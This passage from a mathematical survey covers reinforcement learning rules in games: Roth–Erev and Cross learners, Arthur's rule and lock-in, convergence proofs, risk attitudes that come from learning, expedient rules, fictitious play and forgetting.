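If both actions pay 1 and both propensities start at 1, the Roth–Erev rule becomes the urn that George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger studied in 1923. In *Cycling with a Generalized Urn Scheme and a Learning Algorithm*, Posch (1994) recounts Pólya's proof that the share of each colour converges to a limit that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The Roth–Erev learner therefore settles on a random mixture of the two actions, determined largely by its early draws, whereas a Cross learner with equal payoffs would converge to a single action.

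### The adjusted replicator equation

Stochastic approximation is the theory of random processes that move in shrinking steps. It compares such a process with the differential equation given by its expected motion, using a clock on which round n lasts 1/n of a unit. The total time is infinite because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum, so the process can keep moving indefinitely. The accumulated noise is finite because its variance grows like the sum of 1/n², which converges.

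On this clock, the expected change of x_i per unit of time is (n/Q) x_i (u_i − ū). Q rises by ū per round on average, so once ū has settled, Q is about ūn and n/Q is about 1/ū. This gives

dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū)/ū.

This is the adjusted replicator equation, also named after the biologist John Maynard Smith. It divides an action's advantage by the average payoff, so multiplying all payoffs by ten changes nothing, while adding a positive constant to all of them slows the learner down.

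For a single learner, dividing by ū changes only the speed along the path. With payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4, the odds of A against B eventually grow exponentially at a rate of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 per unit of rescaled time. After n rounds, about log n units have passed, so the odds grow like the square root of n. The Roth–Erev rule avoids lock-in by giving up the bad action very slowly, taking about a hundred times as many rounds to make B ten times rarer.

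In a game, each player divides by its own average payoff. For the same advantage, someone who earns 2 per round learns half as fast as someone who earns 1. This can bend the path as well as change its speed, and Matching Pennies shows the effect clearly. Let the winner receive 2 and the loser 1, and let x and y be the players' probabilities of heads. Under the ordinary equation the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant, so the path is a closed loop. Under the adjusted equation, the logarithm of this product rises at the rate

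(2x − 1)²(2y − 1)²/(ū₁ū₂),

where ū₁ and ū₂ are the two players' average payoffs. The rate is positive except when one player is exactly at even odds, and the product is largest when both are. The path therefore spirals in to the equilibrium, because whichever player is currently losing learns faster.

This agrees with Beggs (2005), *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, which proves that when both players use the Roth–Erev rule in a two-action constant-sum game with a single mixed equilibrium, their strategies converge to it. Beggs also shows that in constant-sum games with more actions, average payoffs converge to the value of the game, the most a player can guarantee. The players also abandon dominated strategies, including those that become dominated only after others are eliminated.

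### Arthur's rule and its constant

An earlier rule also uses propensities but sets the step sizes in advance. The aim of *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents* (Arthur, 1993) was to replace perfectly rational agents in economic models with artificial ones whose learning matched human data from psychological experiments. In the version that later work analysed, the learner adds the payoff as in the Roth–Erev rule, then multiplies all propensities by a common factor so that their total after n rounds is Cn, where C is a positive constant. This leaves the current probabilities unchanged but gives all players the same step size, 1/(Cn), so the associated differential equation is the ordinary replicator equation, up to a constant speed.

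Posch used this rule with C = 1 to study games with two players and two actions each. If the game has a strict Nash equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by deviating alone, play converges to a pair of pure strategies, and it has a positive probability of converging to each strict equilibrium. If the game has no strict equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies, play has a positive probability of cycling around the mixed equilibrium forever. This cycling is the main result of the published article, *Cycling in a stochastic learning algorithm for normal form games* (Posch, 1997).

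The circles take longer and longer because the steps shrink. If round n counts as 1/n units of time, one small circle around the equilibrium takes about 12.6 units with payoffs of 2 and 1 and C = 1. Each circle then needs nearly 290,000 times as many rounds as the one before. To an observer, this would look like slow drift, and the average of each player's probabilities over time does not settle. For his plots, Posch computed the random process for ten million rounds and then continued with the differential equation.

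In 1994 Posch conjectured, but could not prove, that the pure pair reached in the first case must be an equilibrium. He remarked that the noise vanishes at such pairs, which made a proof much harder. His later work showed that the conjecture needed a condition on C. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) gives a counterexample in a game where each player gets 2 from action U and 1 from action D, whatever the other does. If C is below 1, Arthur's rule still has a positive chance of converging to a state where at least one player always chooses D.

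The same product as before gives the probability that a player chooses D forever. If a player has chosen D in every round so far, round n multiplies the probability of U by Cn/(Cn + 1), so over many rounds that probability falls like n^(−1/C). With C = 1/2 it falls like 1/n², which has a finite sum, and a player who starts at even odds chooses D forever with probability 0.297. With C = 2 it falls like 1/√n, which has an infinite sum, so an unbroken run of D has probability zero. The steps shrink as 1/n in both cases, so shrinking steps alone do not prevent lock-in.

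Only the ratio between payoffs and C matters, so the 1994 version with C = 1 fails in the same way if U pays 4 and D pays 2. Posch also showed that lock-in on an unstable state is impossible in two-player, two-action games if C exceeds every payoff. The Roth–Erev rule needs no such condition because, during a run of D, the total for D grows by D's payoff each round. The probability of U therefore falls like 1/n, which is just slow enough that the probabilities over all rounds have an infinite sum.

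Arthur's comparison with people complicates any preference for the safer rule. According to Posch, Arthur found that people exploit what they have learned much faster than this kind of urn does, and may therefore lock in on a worse action. Posch illustrates the danger with two actions. The first pays 100 in a tenth of rounds and 10 otherwise, for an average of 19, while the second averages 46. Someone who happened to receive 100 ten times in a row from the first action, and only 10 from the second, would stay with the first and never test the second again.

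### Why states on the boundary defeat the usual tools

The rest points of the replicator equation, where nothing changes, include every state in which each player uses one pure strategy, however bad, because an action with probability zero stays at zero. These states lie on the boundary of the set of possible strategies, where at least one action has probability zero. A proof that a learner with shrinking steps finds the best action must show that the learner cannot converge to the other pure states.

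A classic theorem of stochastic approximation would establish where the learner ends up if the differential equation led to the same point from every start. The replicator equation does not, since a path that starts with A at zero never reaches A. Starting with positive probabilities does not by itself guarantee that a learner reaches A. Arthur's rule with C below 1 starts that way and has the same differential equation, but it can lock in on the dominated action.

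Another approach is to use Robin Pemantle's 1990 theorem that a random process cannot converge to an unstable rest point if noise keeps pushing it in every direction, much as a pencil cannot stay balanced on its tip on a shaking table. But the noise condition fails at a pure state. When a learner almost always chooses B, its probabilities hardly vary, so the noise disappears as the learner approaches the state we want to exclude.

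Hopkins and Posch found that earlier work had misapplied both theorems. Aldo Rustichini's 1999 proof that a single learner finds the best action misapplied the first, as Beggs had already noticed. Arthur misapplied Pemantle's result to a single learner in 1993, and Jean-François Laslier, Richard Topol and Bernard Walliser misapplied it to games with two players and two actions in 2001. Hopkins and Posch consider the conclusions essentially correct but the proofs faulty. Their counterexample shows that, for Arthur's own rule, the conclusion still requires a large enough C.

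The failure of the usual theorems also affects estimates of speed. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, studied a learning automaton with two actions and shrinking steps. For some sequences of steps, the automaton has a positive chance of approaching the better action infinitely faster than the averaged process does. This can happen in the game above under Arthur's rule with C = 1/2. The probability of D falls like 1/n² on the averaged path, but like 1/n⁴ if the player locks in to the better action and never chooses D again.

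### The proofs that worked

Statisticians researching clinical trials had solved the problem for a single learner before the economists' repairs. Hopkins and Posch report that Stephen Durham, Nancy Flournoy and Wenbin Li proposed in 1998 to assign patients to treatments with an urn. For each new patient, the doctor draws a ball, gives the treatment its colour indicates, and returns the ball. If the treatment succeeds, the doctor adds another ball of the same colour. This is the Roth–Erev rule with payoffs of 1 and 0. Durham, Flournoy and Li proved that, with probability one, it assigns only the treatment with the highest success rate in the limit.

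Their proof gives each ball its own random clock and draws the ball whenever its clock rings. This does not alter the order in which colours come up, but it makes each colour multiply independently of the others, at a rate equal to its treatment's chance of success. The first derivation of the replicator equation also began with types that grow exponentially at different rates. With success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the number of balls for the worse treatment eventually grows only like the square root of the number for the better one. When the number of patients quadruples, the number who have received the worse treatment only about doubles.

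In a game, giving each ball its own clock does not make the colours evolve independently, because each player's payoffs depend on the other's urn. Beggs extended the single-learner result to general positive payoffs and obtained his results for dominated strategies and constant-sum games. Hopkins and Posch then proved that, in any game with finitely many players and actions, the Roth–Erev rule has probability zero of converging to a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, provided every propensity starts positive and payoffs lie between two positive bounds. Under the same conditions, it also has probability zero of converging to a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the adjusted equation, meaning that some small deviations from it grow exponentially. With two players, linear instability under the ordinary equation is equivalent, so the ordinary equation can be used to check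 for it.

The proof for a rest point that is not an equilibrium is by contradiction, and the running example with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4 contains its main steps. Suppose that A's probability x went to zero. Payoffs are bounded, so Q grows at most in proportion to n, and x cannot fall faster than a constant divided by n. The sum of these probabilities is infinite, so the learner chooses A infinitely often and A's propensity grows without limit. If x went to zero, 1/x would go to infinity. But in this example 1/x falls on average whenever A's propensity exceeds 0.8, and a positive quantity that falls on average in every round has probability zero of going to infinity. So x does not go to zero.

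The argument is different for an unstable Nash equilibrium, where no unused action earns more than the equilibrium payoff. The deviations that grow involve only actions already in use, and for these the noise has not vanished. This let Hopkins and Posch use Odile Brandière's 1998 theorem, which requires noise only in the unstable directions.

As an application, they prove that the Roth–Erev rule converges with probability one to a pure Nash equilibrium in a class of coordination games that includes the Stag Hunt. Two such learners end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare, not at the mixed equilibrium, where each hunts stag with probability 2/3. Which outcome they reach depends on chance and on where they start. Less is known about games in which the players' interests conflict. Beggs's convergence theorem for constant-sum games does not automatically apply when we rescale each player's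 payoffs separately, because this can change the adjusted equation while leaving the paths of the ordinary one essentially unchanged.

### How long the learner stays near the path

A theorem about where learning ends does not establish whether the learner follows the replicator path on the way. The finite-horizon theorem allows for small errors that grow exponentially. Near a strict equilibrium, however, errors shrink, because neighbouring replicator paths approach one another exponentially fast. *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement* (Ianni, 2011) uses this fact. Old errors then shrink while new ones become smaller and smaller.

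Her theorem applies to Roth–Erev learners who are close to a strict equilibrium after n₀ rounds. The probability that they ever move more than a small distance ε from the replicator path is at most (C/ε²) Σ_{j≥n₀} 1/j², where C is a constant. The sum is about 1/n₀, so doubling the number of rounds already played roughly halves the bound. Under Cross's rule, by contrast, learners with the same choice probabilities run the same risk however many rounds they have played.

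Ianni claims in the abstract that learners who have come close enough to a strict equilibrium after some time will reach it with probability one, but proves only that the probability approaches one as n₀ grows. No stronger result holds in the Stag Hunt, because however long two learners have mostly hunted stag, there is some chance that both will choose hare for thousands of rounds in a row and then settle on it.

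## What a reinforcement learner can be said to maximise, 1996–2013

A learner that always chooses its best action makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected payoff. Until then it sometimes chooses worse actions, so it can resemble a maximiser only in how its behaviour changes. For a single learner whose actions have fixed mean payoffs, the replicator equation describes exactly how the average payoff changes as it learns.

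### Average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance

The learner's average payoff is ū = Σ x_i u_i. If the u_i are fixed, ū changes only because the probabilities do, so

dū/dt = Σ u_i dx_i/dt = Σ x_i u_i (u_i − ū).

Deviations from an average cancel, which means that Σ x_i (u_i − ū) = 0. Subtracting ū times this sum therefore changes nothing and gives

dū/dt = Σ x_i (u_i − ū)².

The right-hand side is the variance of the actions' mean payoffs, weighted by the actions' probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so the average payoff never falls, and it stops rising only when all the actions still in use have the same mean payoff. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated a similar theorem, that selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness.

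If two actions have average payoffs of 0.8 and 0.4 and the learner is equally likely to choose either, each payoff is 0.2 away from the overall average of 0.6. The variance is 0.04, so the average payoff rises at a rate of 0.04. When the better action has a probability of 0.99, the rate is only about 0.0016, because the learner almost always chooses that action. Random variation in the payoff of a single action doesn't affect the rate. If both actions paid 0.6 on average, the variance across actions and the rate would be zero, even if one of them always paid either 1 or nothing.

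For Cross's rule, this result doesn't require small steps. With fixed payoffs, ū is linear in the probabilities, so its expected gain in one round is exactly θ times the variance for any θ. In the example with θ = 0.1, the expected gain is 0.004 per round.

A learner whose average payoff always rises may still choose an inferior action more often for a while. Suppose three actions pay 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average payoff is 0.32. The middle action gains probability at a rate of 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.084, and the best action at only 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048, because the learner tries it less often. The middle action's probability keeps growing until the average payoff passes 0.6, then falls.

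### Payoffs can fall when several learners improve

In a game, the payoffs u_i change as the other player learns, which adds a second term to the rate of change of ū. Suppose both learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probability 0.5. Defecting then yields 0.2 more than cooperating. The variance is 0.01, so each learner's own adjustment raises its payoff at a rate of 0.01. But the other learner's probability of cooperating is falling at a rate of 0.05, and a learner gets 0.6 more on average against a cooperating opponent than against a defecting one (0.75 against 0.15). This lowers each learner's payoff at a rate of 0.03. Each payoff therefore falls at a net rate of 0.02, although both learners are moving towards better replies. Two learners who initially cooperate 95% of the time start with an average payoff of about 0.59 and end near 0.2.

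If both players always receive the same payoff, the second term also helps to raise it, and the shared payoff rises at a rate equal to the sum of the two variances. Such a pair behaves as if it were pursuing a common goal, although it may stop at the worse of two equilibria.

In Matching Pennies, by contrast, no quantity that depends only on the players' probabilities, whether payoff or anything else, rises throughout learning. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and player 1 wins when the coins match. If player 2 mostly shows heads, player 1 shifts towards heads and begins to win more often, so player 2 shifts towards tails. Once player 2 shows tails more than half the time, player 1 loses more often with heads than with tails and shifts towards tails. Both players soon return to the probabilities they started with. A quantity that rose all the way around this loop would have to be higher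 at the end than at the start, although the probabilities are the same.

Neither player profits over a full loop. Let x be player 1's probability of heads. The logarithm of x(1 − x) changes at minus twice the amount by which player 1's payoff exceeds 0.5. Since the logarithm returns to its old value after a loop, player 1's payoff averages 0.5, the same as it would have earned by tossing its coin.

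### Reinforcement in the role of utility

Even for a single learner, "payoff" needs an interpretation. In Cross's rule, it is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the probabilities move. People in an experiment receive money and rats receive food, so these outcomes have to be converted into such a number. The result about variance applies to the converted number, which is better called reinforcement.

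Suppose a learner chooses between a sure payment of 4 and a gamble with an even chance of 9 or 0.

| Reinforcement from a payment of m | Sure 4 | Gamble on 9 or 0 | Choice in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m/10 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Gamble |
| √m/4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | Sure payment |

Both learners follow Cross's rule and approach the action with the higher average reinforcement, but only the first ends up with the option that pays more money on average. An economist watching the second would call it risk-averse. In expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest average utility. Someone whose utility is the square root of money would take the sure 4.

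In *Learning and Risk Aversion*, Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) proved the general result for Cross's rule with any continuous function that assigns each payment a reinforcement between 0 and 1. If the steps are small enough, the learner will very probably end up always choosing an action that maximises the function's expected value. The learner must start with a positive probability of choosing such an action, but it needs no beliefs about the odds.

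The match with utility is even closer than this, because changing the zero point or unit of the reinforcement function leaves the learner's limit path the same apart from its speed, just as changing those of a person's utility function leaves all their choices the same.

This also makes the as-if claim falsifiable. An observer could first give the learner sure payments of 4 and 9 and measure how far each payment moves the learner's probabilities. If the 9 moves them only one and a half times as far as the 4, and a payment of 0 leaves them unchanged, the observer should predict that the learner will come to prefer the sure 4 to the gamble.

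### Risk attitudes produced by learning

Some learning rules produce a nonlinear response to money even though they contain no utility function. In *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996), the organisation theorist James March simulated several learning models from psychology on repeated choices between a sure option and a risky one. The learners tended to avoid risk when the outcomes were gains and to seek it when the outcomes were losses.

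In fractional adjustment, one of March's models, a learner that gains a payment of m multiplies the probability of the action it did not choose by (1 − α)^m, where α is a fixed fraction. Each unit of money removes the same fraction of the remaining probability, so each removes less than the one before. Oyarzun and Sarin point out that this is Cross's rule with a reinforcement of 1 − (1 − α)^m. As a utility function, this has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person's reluctance to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have.

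With α = 0.1, the sure 4 gives a reinforcement of 0.344 and the gamble 0.306 on average, so the expected motion is towards the sure payment. With α = 0.01, the figures are 0.039 and 0.043, and the expected motion is towards the gamble. The direction changes at an α of about 0.05. Two people who want money equally could therefore appear to differ in their taste for risk only because one reacts more strongly to each unit of money.

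There are therefore two ways to slow this learner down, and they lead to different limits. Oyarzun and Sarin shrink the whole change by a factor θ and leave α fixed. This preserves the curve, and the limit path maximises expected utility with that curve as the utility function. If α goes to zero instead, the response becomes proportional to m, and the limit path maximises expected money.

For losses, the model lowers the probability of the chosen action by the same kind of formula. Suppose α = 0.1 and the learner is initially equally likely to choose a certain loss of 4 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 8 or nothing. Choosing the sure loss lowers its probability by 0.172. Choosing the gamble lowers its probability by 0.285 half the time and not at all otherwise, an average of 0.142. The average reduction is larger for the sure loss, so the learner drifts towards the gamble.

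Under the Roth–Erev rule, the step after a payment of m is m/(Q + m), where Q is the total propensity. This step also grows less than proportionally with the payment, but it gets closer to proportional as Q grows. In the choice between the sure 4 and the gamble on 9 or 0, the expected motion favours the sure payment while Q is below 36 and the gamble afterwards. A learner that starts with Q = 2 reaches 36 after about eight rounds. An experimenter who stopped before then would record risk aversion, even though the learner's expected motion later favours the gamble, which pays more on average.

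*Learning to deal with risk* reports simulations in which Roth–Erev learners and Börgers and Sarin's learners chose between two options with the same mean payoff but different spreads. On average, the learners made risk-averse choices.

A second cause of apparent risk aversion is that a learner stops trying an option after bad luck with it, and so never finds out that it was bad luck. After good luck, the learner keeps choosing the option, and later outcomes correct the mistaken impression. This effect does not depend on the curvature of the response. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Jerker Denrell and March called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

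The effect can be strong. Suppose a learner facing the same gamble tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. Half of these learners get 0 from the gamble and never return to it. The other half get 9 and keep gambling, but they also quit for good if their average ever drops below 4. More than four in five learners end up with the sure 4, even though the gamble pays 4.5 on average and the learner treats every unit of money alike.

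Cross's rule is almost free of this effect when its steps are small, because a short run of bad luck doesn't move the probabilities far and the learner keeps sampling both options. Small steps do not remove the effect of the curve in the response. The difference matters for what the simulations can support, because much of their risk aversion may come from learning in large steps and would disappear in the limit that Börgers and Sarin studied.

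Simulations also cover only the gambles someone chose to simulate. Oyarzun and Sarin asked which rules favour safer actions in every possible set of gambles. They call an action safest if every risk-averse expected utility maximiser would be willing to choose it over any other. A rule is monotonically risk-averse if the total probability it gives to the safest actions is never expected to fall, whatever the gambles.

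They found that two conditions are necessary and sufficient. When all actions have the same distribution of payoffs, the rule must produce no expected change in the probabilities of choosing them. And when the learner chooses one action, the new probability of each other action must be a convex function of the payment, meaning that each further unit takes away no more probability than the one before. Fractional adjustment for gains and the Roth–Erev rule satisfy both conditions. March's other models fail the first. In those models, the learner keeps a score that tracks each action's past payments and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. If all actions pay the same but one score is too low and the others are too high, the probability of the action with the low score rises as payments correct the scores. For such rules, there are gambles in which the learner would not choose the safest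 option more often, despite March's simulation results.

Oyarzun and Sarin proved that slow versions of monotonically risk-averse rules converge with high probability to the safest actions, provided that the response to risk doesn't fade away. The Roth–Erev rule may fail that condition because its steps shrink. In *Mean and variance responsive learning*, Oyarzun and Sarin studied learners that seek a high mean payoff and low variance, and found that a concern for variance puts the square of the payoff into the learning rule.

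### Rules that improve in every environment

Many learning rules respond nonlinearly to payoffs, so the link between Cross's rule and the replicator equation could be a coincidence of one formula. In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) asked which rules reliably improve the performance of a learner that knows almost nothing about its environment and sees only the payoff of the action it took.

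Börgers and colleagues studied two kinds of improvement. A learning rule is absolutely expedient if the learner's expected payoff rises from each period to the next in every environment where the actions' mean payoffs differ. It is monotone if the probability of choosing the best actions is always expected to rise. They found that the many rules with these properties are all related to the replicator equation.

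A rule that works in every environment cannot have a curved response to payoffs. The learner with square-root reinforcement moves towards the sure 4 and away from the gamble that pays 4.5 on average, so its average income in money falls. Any other curved response also fails for some pair of actions, because only a linear response depends on the mean payoff alone.

Oyarzun and Sarin restate the formula for rules of this kind, and the expected motion follows from it:

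expected change in x_i = x_i Σ_j x_j B_ji (u_i − u_j).

Here B_ji is the strength with which a payoff from action j takes probability away from action i. If every B_ji equals θ, the sum reduces to θ(u_i − ū) and the formula is Cross's rule again. The strengths may differ between pairs of actions and may change with the learner's probabilities, subject to a condition that keeps the expected changes summing to zero. For example, a learner could let a good result on one motorway count less against another motorway than against the train. If all the strengths are positive, the best action gains probability on average.

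The variance result generalises in the same way. In *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules*, Oyarzun (2014) wrote the expected change in payoff as a quadratic form, a fixed-weight sum of products of pairs of relative payoffs, and used it to characterise all absolutely expedient rules. When the strengths B_ij are the same in both directions, each pair of actions contributes x_i x_j B_ij (u_i − u_j)² to the expected gain. If all strengths equal θ, these contributions add up to θ times the variance.

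Cross's rule has all the properties that Börgers and colleagues studied, but the Roth–Erev rule has none. The converse therefore does not cover one of the most widely used models of human learning. It concerns rules that always improve performance, and people may well learn by rules that usually, but not always, improve it.

For two actions, Börgers and colleagues also show that one absolutely expedient rule dominates all the others. By the formula, the rule with the highest expected gain in a single round is the one with the largest B that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. When the two actions are equally likely, this B is 2, twice the value for Cross's rule with θ = 1. A payoff of 1 then raises the probability of the chosen action to 1, and a payoff of 0 lowers it to 0.

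Suppose that A succeeds in 80% of rounds and B in 40%, with payoffs of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Starting from even odds, this learner settles permanently after one round, on A with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and on B with probability 0.3. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.68, the largest possible gain in one round, and never improves again. A learner using Cross's rule with θ = 0.1 gains only 0.004 in that round, but fewer than one in 500 such learners end up with B.

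### Improvement, optimality and goals

Saying that a learner maximises something can mean that its expected performance improves at every moment, that it eventually settles on the best action, or that it pursues a goal. Steady expected improvement does not guarantee that the learner settles on the best action, as lock-in under Cross's rule shows. *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (Oyarzun and Ruf, 2012) shows that the guarantee nearly holds if the probability p of the best action is expected to rise by at least δp(1 − p) in each round, where δ stays above some positive number. With small enough steps, the learner then settles on the best action with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

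However, how small the steps must be depends on the payoff distributions, which the learner doesn't know. Oyarzun and Ruf avoid this problem by shrinking the steps over time. Their example starts from a rule in which a success moves the probability a fixed fraction of the way towards the chosen action. Dividing that fraction by the number of rounds played so far plus two ensures that the learner reaches the better action with probability one. The fraction is at most 1, which agrees with the condition Posch found for Arthur's rule, where the steps also had to be small enough relative to the payoffs.

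A learner can also reach the best action without improving at every moment. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.8 and action B always gives 0.4, and a learner chooses each action in proportion to its estimate of that action's reward. Its estimates start at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it chooses A with probability 0.9. After each choice, it moves the chosen action's estimate halfway to the reward it received. Choosing A lowers the estimate for A, and choosing B raises the estimate for B. Either way, the learner becomes less likely to choose A, and on average the probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.88.

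This learner does worse for a while as it corrects errors in its estimates that had happened to help it. But Oyarzun and Sarin describe related learners that do very well in the long run. These learners average past payoffs, usually choose the action with the highest average and keep trying the others occasionally. Their averages become accurate, and they eventually choose the best action nearly all the time. A definition of maximisation that required steady improvement would exclude them.

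Showing that a learner pursues a goal is harder, because it requires knowing what produces the learner's choices. In *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001) warn against confusing the statement that expected utility represents a person's preferences with the statement that the person uses it to decide what to choose. Their model shows how much the two can differ. The agent's target is the average of what it has received so far, and it always picks the option most likely to meet that target.

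Suppose two options give normally distributed payments, the first with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4. An agent with a target of 3 picks the first, which meets the target about 98% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. Its payments average 5, so its target rises. Once the target passes about 4.67, the second option is more likely to meet it. The agent switches, its target approaches 6, and it stays with the second option, which has the higher mean.

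From then on it chooses like someone who maximises expected money. DellaVigna and LiCalzi describe it as having learned "to make risk neutral choices" without learning "to be risk neutral". It never compares expected values, and its attitude to risk still depends on its target. It would be cautious if offered only options with means above the target, and would take risks if offered only options with means below it.

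A learner under Cross's rule and an agent with a goal would respond differently to a change in circumstances. Suppose a learner with reinforcement m/10 chooses the gamble on 9 or 0 with probability 0.95 over the sure 4, and the experimenter then announces that the prize of 9 is now 1. Someone who wanted money and understood the announcement would switch at once. The announcement doesn't affect the learner. On its limit path with θ = 0.1, it remains more likely to choose the gamble for about 84 rounds, as if it preferred the worse option.

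### The case for expected utility and the case against it

In 1996, a year before the theorem appeared in print, Börgers criticised research on learning and evolution for focusing mostly on equilibrium selection, or which equilibrium players reach when a game has several. He argued that the question of when rationality arises comes first logically, is more urgent in practice and offers a better chance of progress.

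Later results partly answer his question. Behaviour should come to look rational where people face the same choice repeatedly, the payoffs don't change, no single outcome changes their habits much and nobody else's learning interferes. It should look less rational where one of these conditions fails. This goes further than Alchian and Friedman's appeals to selection among firms, because it applies within one person and can be tested.

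The reinforcement function gives expected utility theory its best support. Economists usually have to assume that people know the odds, or have beliefs about them, and weigh utilities accordingly. A learner following Cross's rule does none of this, yet in the limit it treats gambles exactly as the theory requires, using a function that can be measured beforehand from its reactions to sure payments. Börgers and colleagues showed, conversely, that every rule that reliably improves a poorly informed learner's performance belongs to the same family. This strengthens the case and helps to answer Börgers's earlier complaint about special learning rules.

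The first objection to treating the reinforcement function as a utility function is that nothing makes it match what the person wants. Someone may care only about money and still respond to a payment of 9 only one and a half times as strongly as to a payment of 4, because each additional unit makes less of an impression. That person ends up with the sure 4 and loses 0.5 per round by their own standard. Calling the reinforcement function their utility would mistake a flaw in their learning for a preference. Oyarzun and Sarin's theorem also allows any continuous function, so it gives no reason to expect the utility functions that economists usually assume.

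Another objection comes from games, where payoffs can fall or cycle even while every learner improves its replies. Selection may even preserve strategies that no maximiser would choose. *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* gives an example in which a strategy that is never the best, whatever the rest of the population does, survives when players inherit pure strategies. The example depends on change in discrete steps, so it is a stronger objection for learners that take large steps than for the continuous-time limit.

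Expected utility theory is mostly about choices between options whose odds are known. Oyarzun and Sarin state that their results have no implications for such choices and do not explain where people's attitudes to risk come from. A person who has learned to avoid a gamble by trying it might accept it on being told the odds, without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also has little bearing on decisions that people face only a few times. Oyarzun and Sarin mention selling a house and choosing a school for one's children, which nobody does often enough for the average over many small steps to matter.

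On balance, the limit supports a claim about habits. In a stable environment, a slow learner under Cross's rule comes to act as if it maximised expected reinforcement, and the steps along the way increase expected reinforcement on average. To conclude that a person maximises expected utility, an economist also needs evidence that reinforcement follows what the person values and that the person would choose the same way when told the odds.

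## Exploration, forgetting and populations of learners, 2002–2026

The learners described so far only reinforce their own choices. People also experiment, forget old results and work out what they would have earned by acting differently. In several well-known models, these habits add one term to the replicator equation that keeps every action in use.

### Experimentation and noisy best replies

A common way to add experimentation to the Roth–Erev rule is to credit a small fraction ε of each payoff to the actions the learner did not take. Suppose again that A pays 0.8 and B pays 0.4, and let x be the probability of A. Averaging over the learner's choices gives

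expected change in x ≈ [0.4x(1 − x) + ε(0.4 − 1.2x)]/Q,

where Q is the total propensity. The first term is the replicator motion. The second stops the learner from abandoning B, because B receives some credit whenever A pays. With ε = 0.05, the expected motion stops at x = 0.905.

Stochastic fictitious play describes a learner who reasons much more. The player records how often the opponent has taken each action and calculates v_i, the average payoff action i would earn against those frequencies. It then chooses action i with probability proportional to e^(v_i/T), the softmax formula. At a low temperature T, the player nearly always takes the action with the highest v_i, and at a high temperature it chooses almost at random.

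After n rounds, one more observation moves the recorded frequencies by a fraction 1/(n + 1), so v_i moves on average by (u_i − v_i)/(n + 1), where u_i is the action's mean payoff against the opponent's current strategy. Under softmax, ln(x_i/x_k) equals (v_i − v_k)/T, so

expected change in ln(x_i/x_k) = [(u_i − u_k) − T ln(x_i/x_k)]/[T(n + 1)].

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities would grow at the rate u_i − u_k. The extra term pulls this ratio back towards 1.

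In *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games*, Hopkins (2002) showed that the expected motion of both reinforcement with experimentation and stochastic fictitious play follows a perturbed replicator equation. In many cases they therefore lead to the same long-run behaviour, although only fictitious play requires players to know the game and see their opponent's moves. Hopkins also proved that if a mixed equilibrium is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play, it is locally stable under perturbed reinforcement. In the working paper, Hopkins (2000) had claimed that the local stability of mixed equilibria is identical under the two models, but the published abstract includes only the one-way result.

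An experimenter will therefore find it hard to tell which model people follow by looking at where play settles. According to Hopkins, the main identifiable difference is that fictitious play is faster. In the formulas above, the fictitious player's step is about 1/(Tn) and the Roth–Erev learner's is about 1/(ūn), so with T = 0.1 and an average payoff of 0.6, fictitious play is six times as fast. It would be slower only if T exceeded 0.6, and if one action were worth 0.4 more than the alternative, such a player would choose it less than two-thirds of the time.

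Even speed is imperfect evidence in a short experiment. In the first round, a Roth–Erev learner with an initial total propensity of 1 moves 44% of the way towards an action that pays 0.8. The experimenter must estimate that propensity from the same few choices used to distinguish the models.

### Forgetting and the entropy term

In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) derived a similar equation by assuming imperfect memory. Each learner keeps a score S_i for each action i. At every update, it reduces each score by a fraction α and adds the latest reward for that action. It chooses action i with probability proportional to e^(βS_i), where β sets how strongly scores affect choices.

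Suppose that many rounds pass between updates, so the learner can use the average reward u_i of every action. In continuous time, the scores then follow

dS_i/dt = u_i − αS_i.

Differentiating the choice probabilities gives

dx_i/dt = βx_i (dS_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dS_j/dt).

We substitute the first equation into the second. The rewards produce β(u_i − ū). The lost scores produce −α(βS_i − Σ_j x_j βS_j), and since β(S_i − S_j) equals ln(x_i/x_j), the scores drop out:

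dx_i/dt = x_i [β(u_i − ū) − α Σ_j x_j ln(x_i/x_j)].

With perfect memory, α is zero and the equation reduces to the replicator equation, as it does for exponential weights. Forgetting adds the sum on the right, which raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. If the learner stopped receiving rewards, all its scores would decay to zero and it would end up choosing all actions with equal probability.

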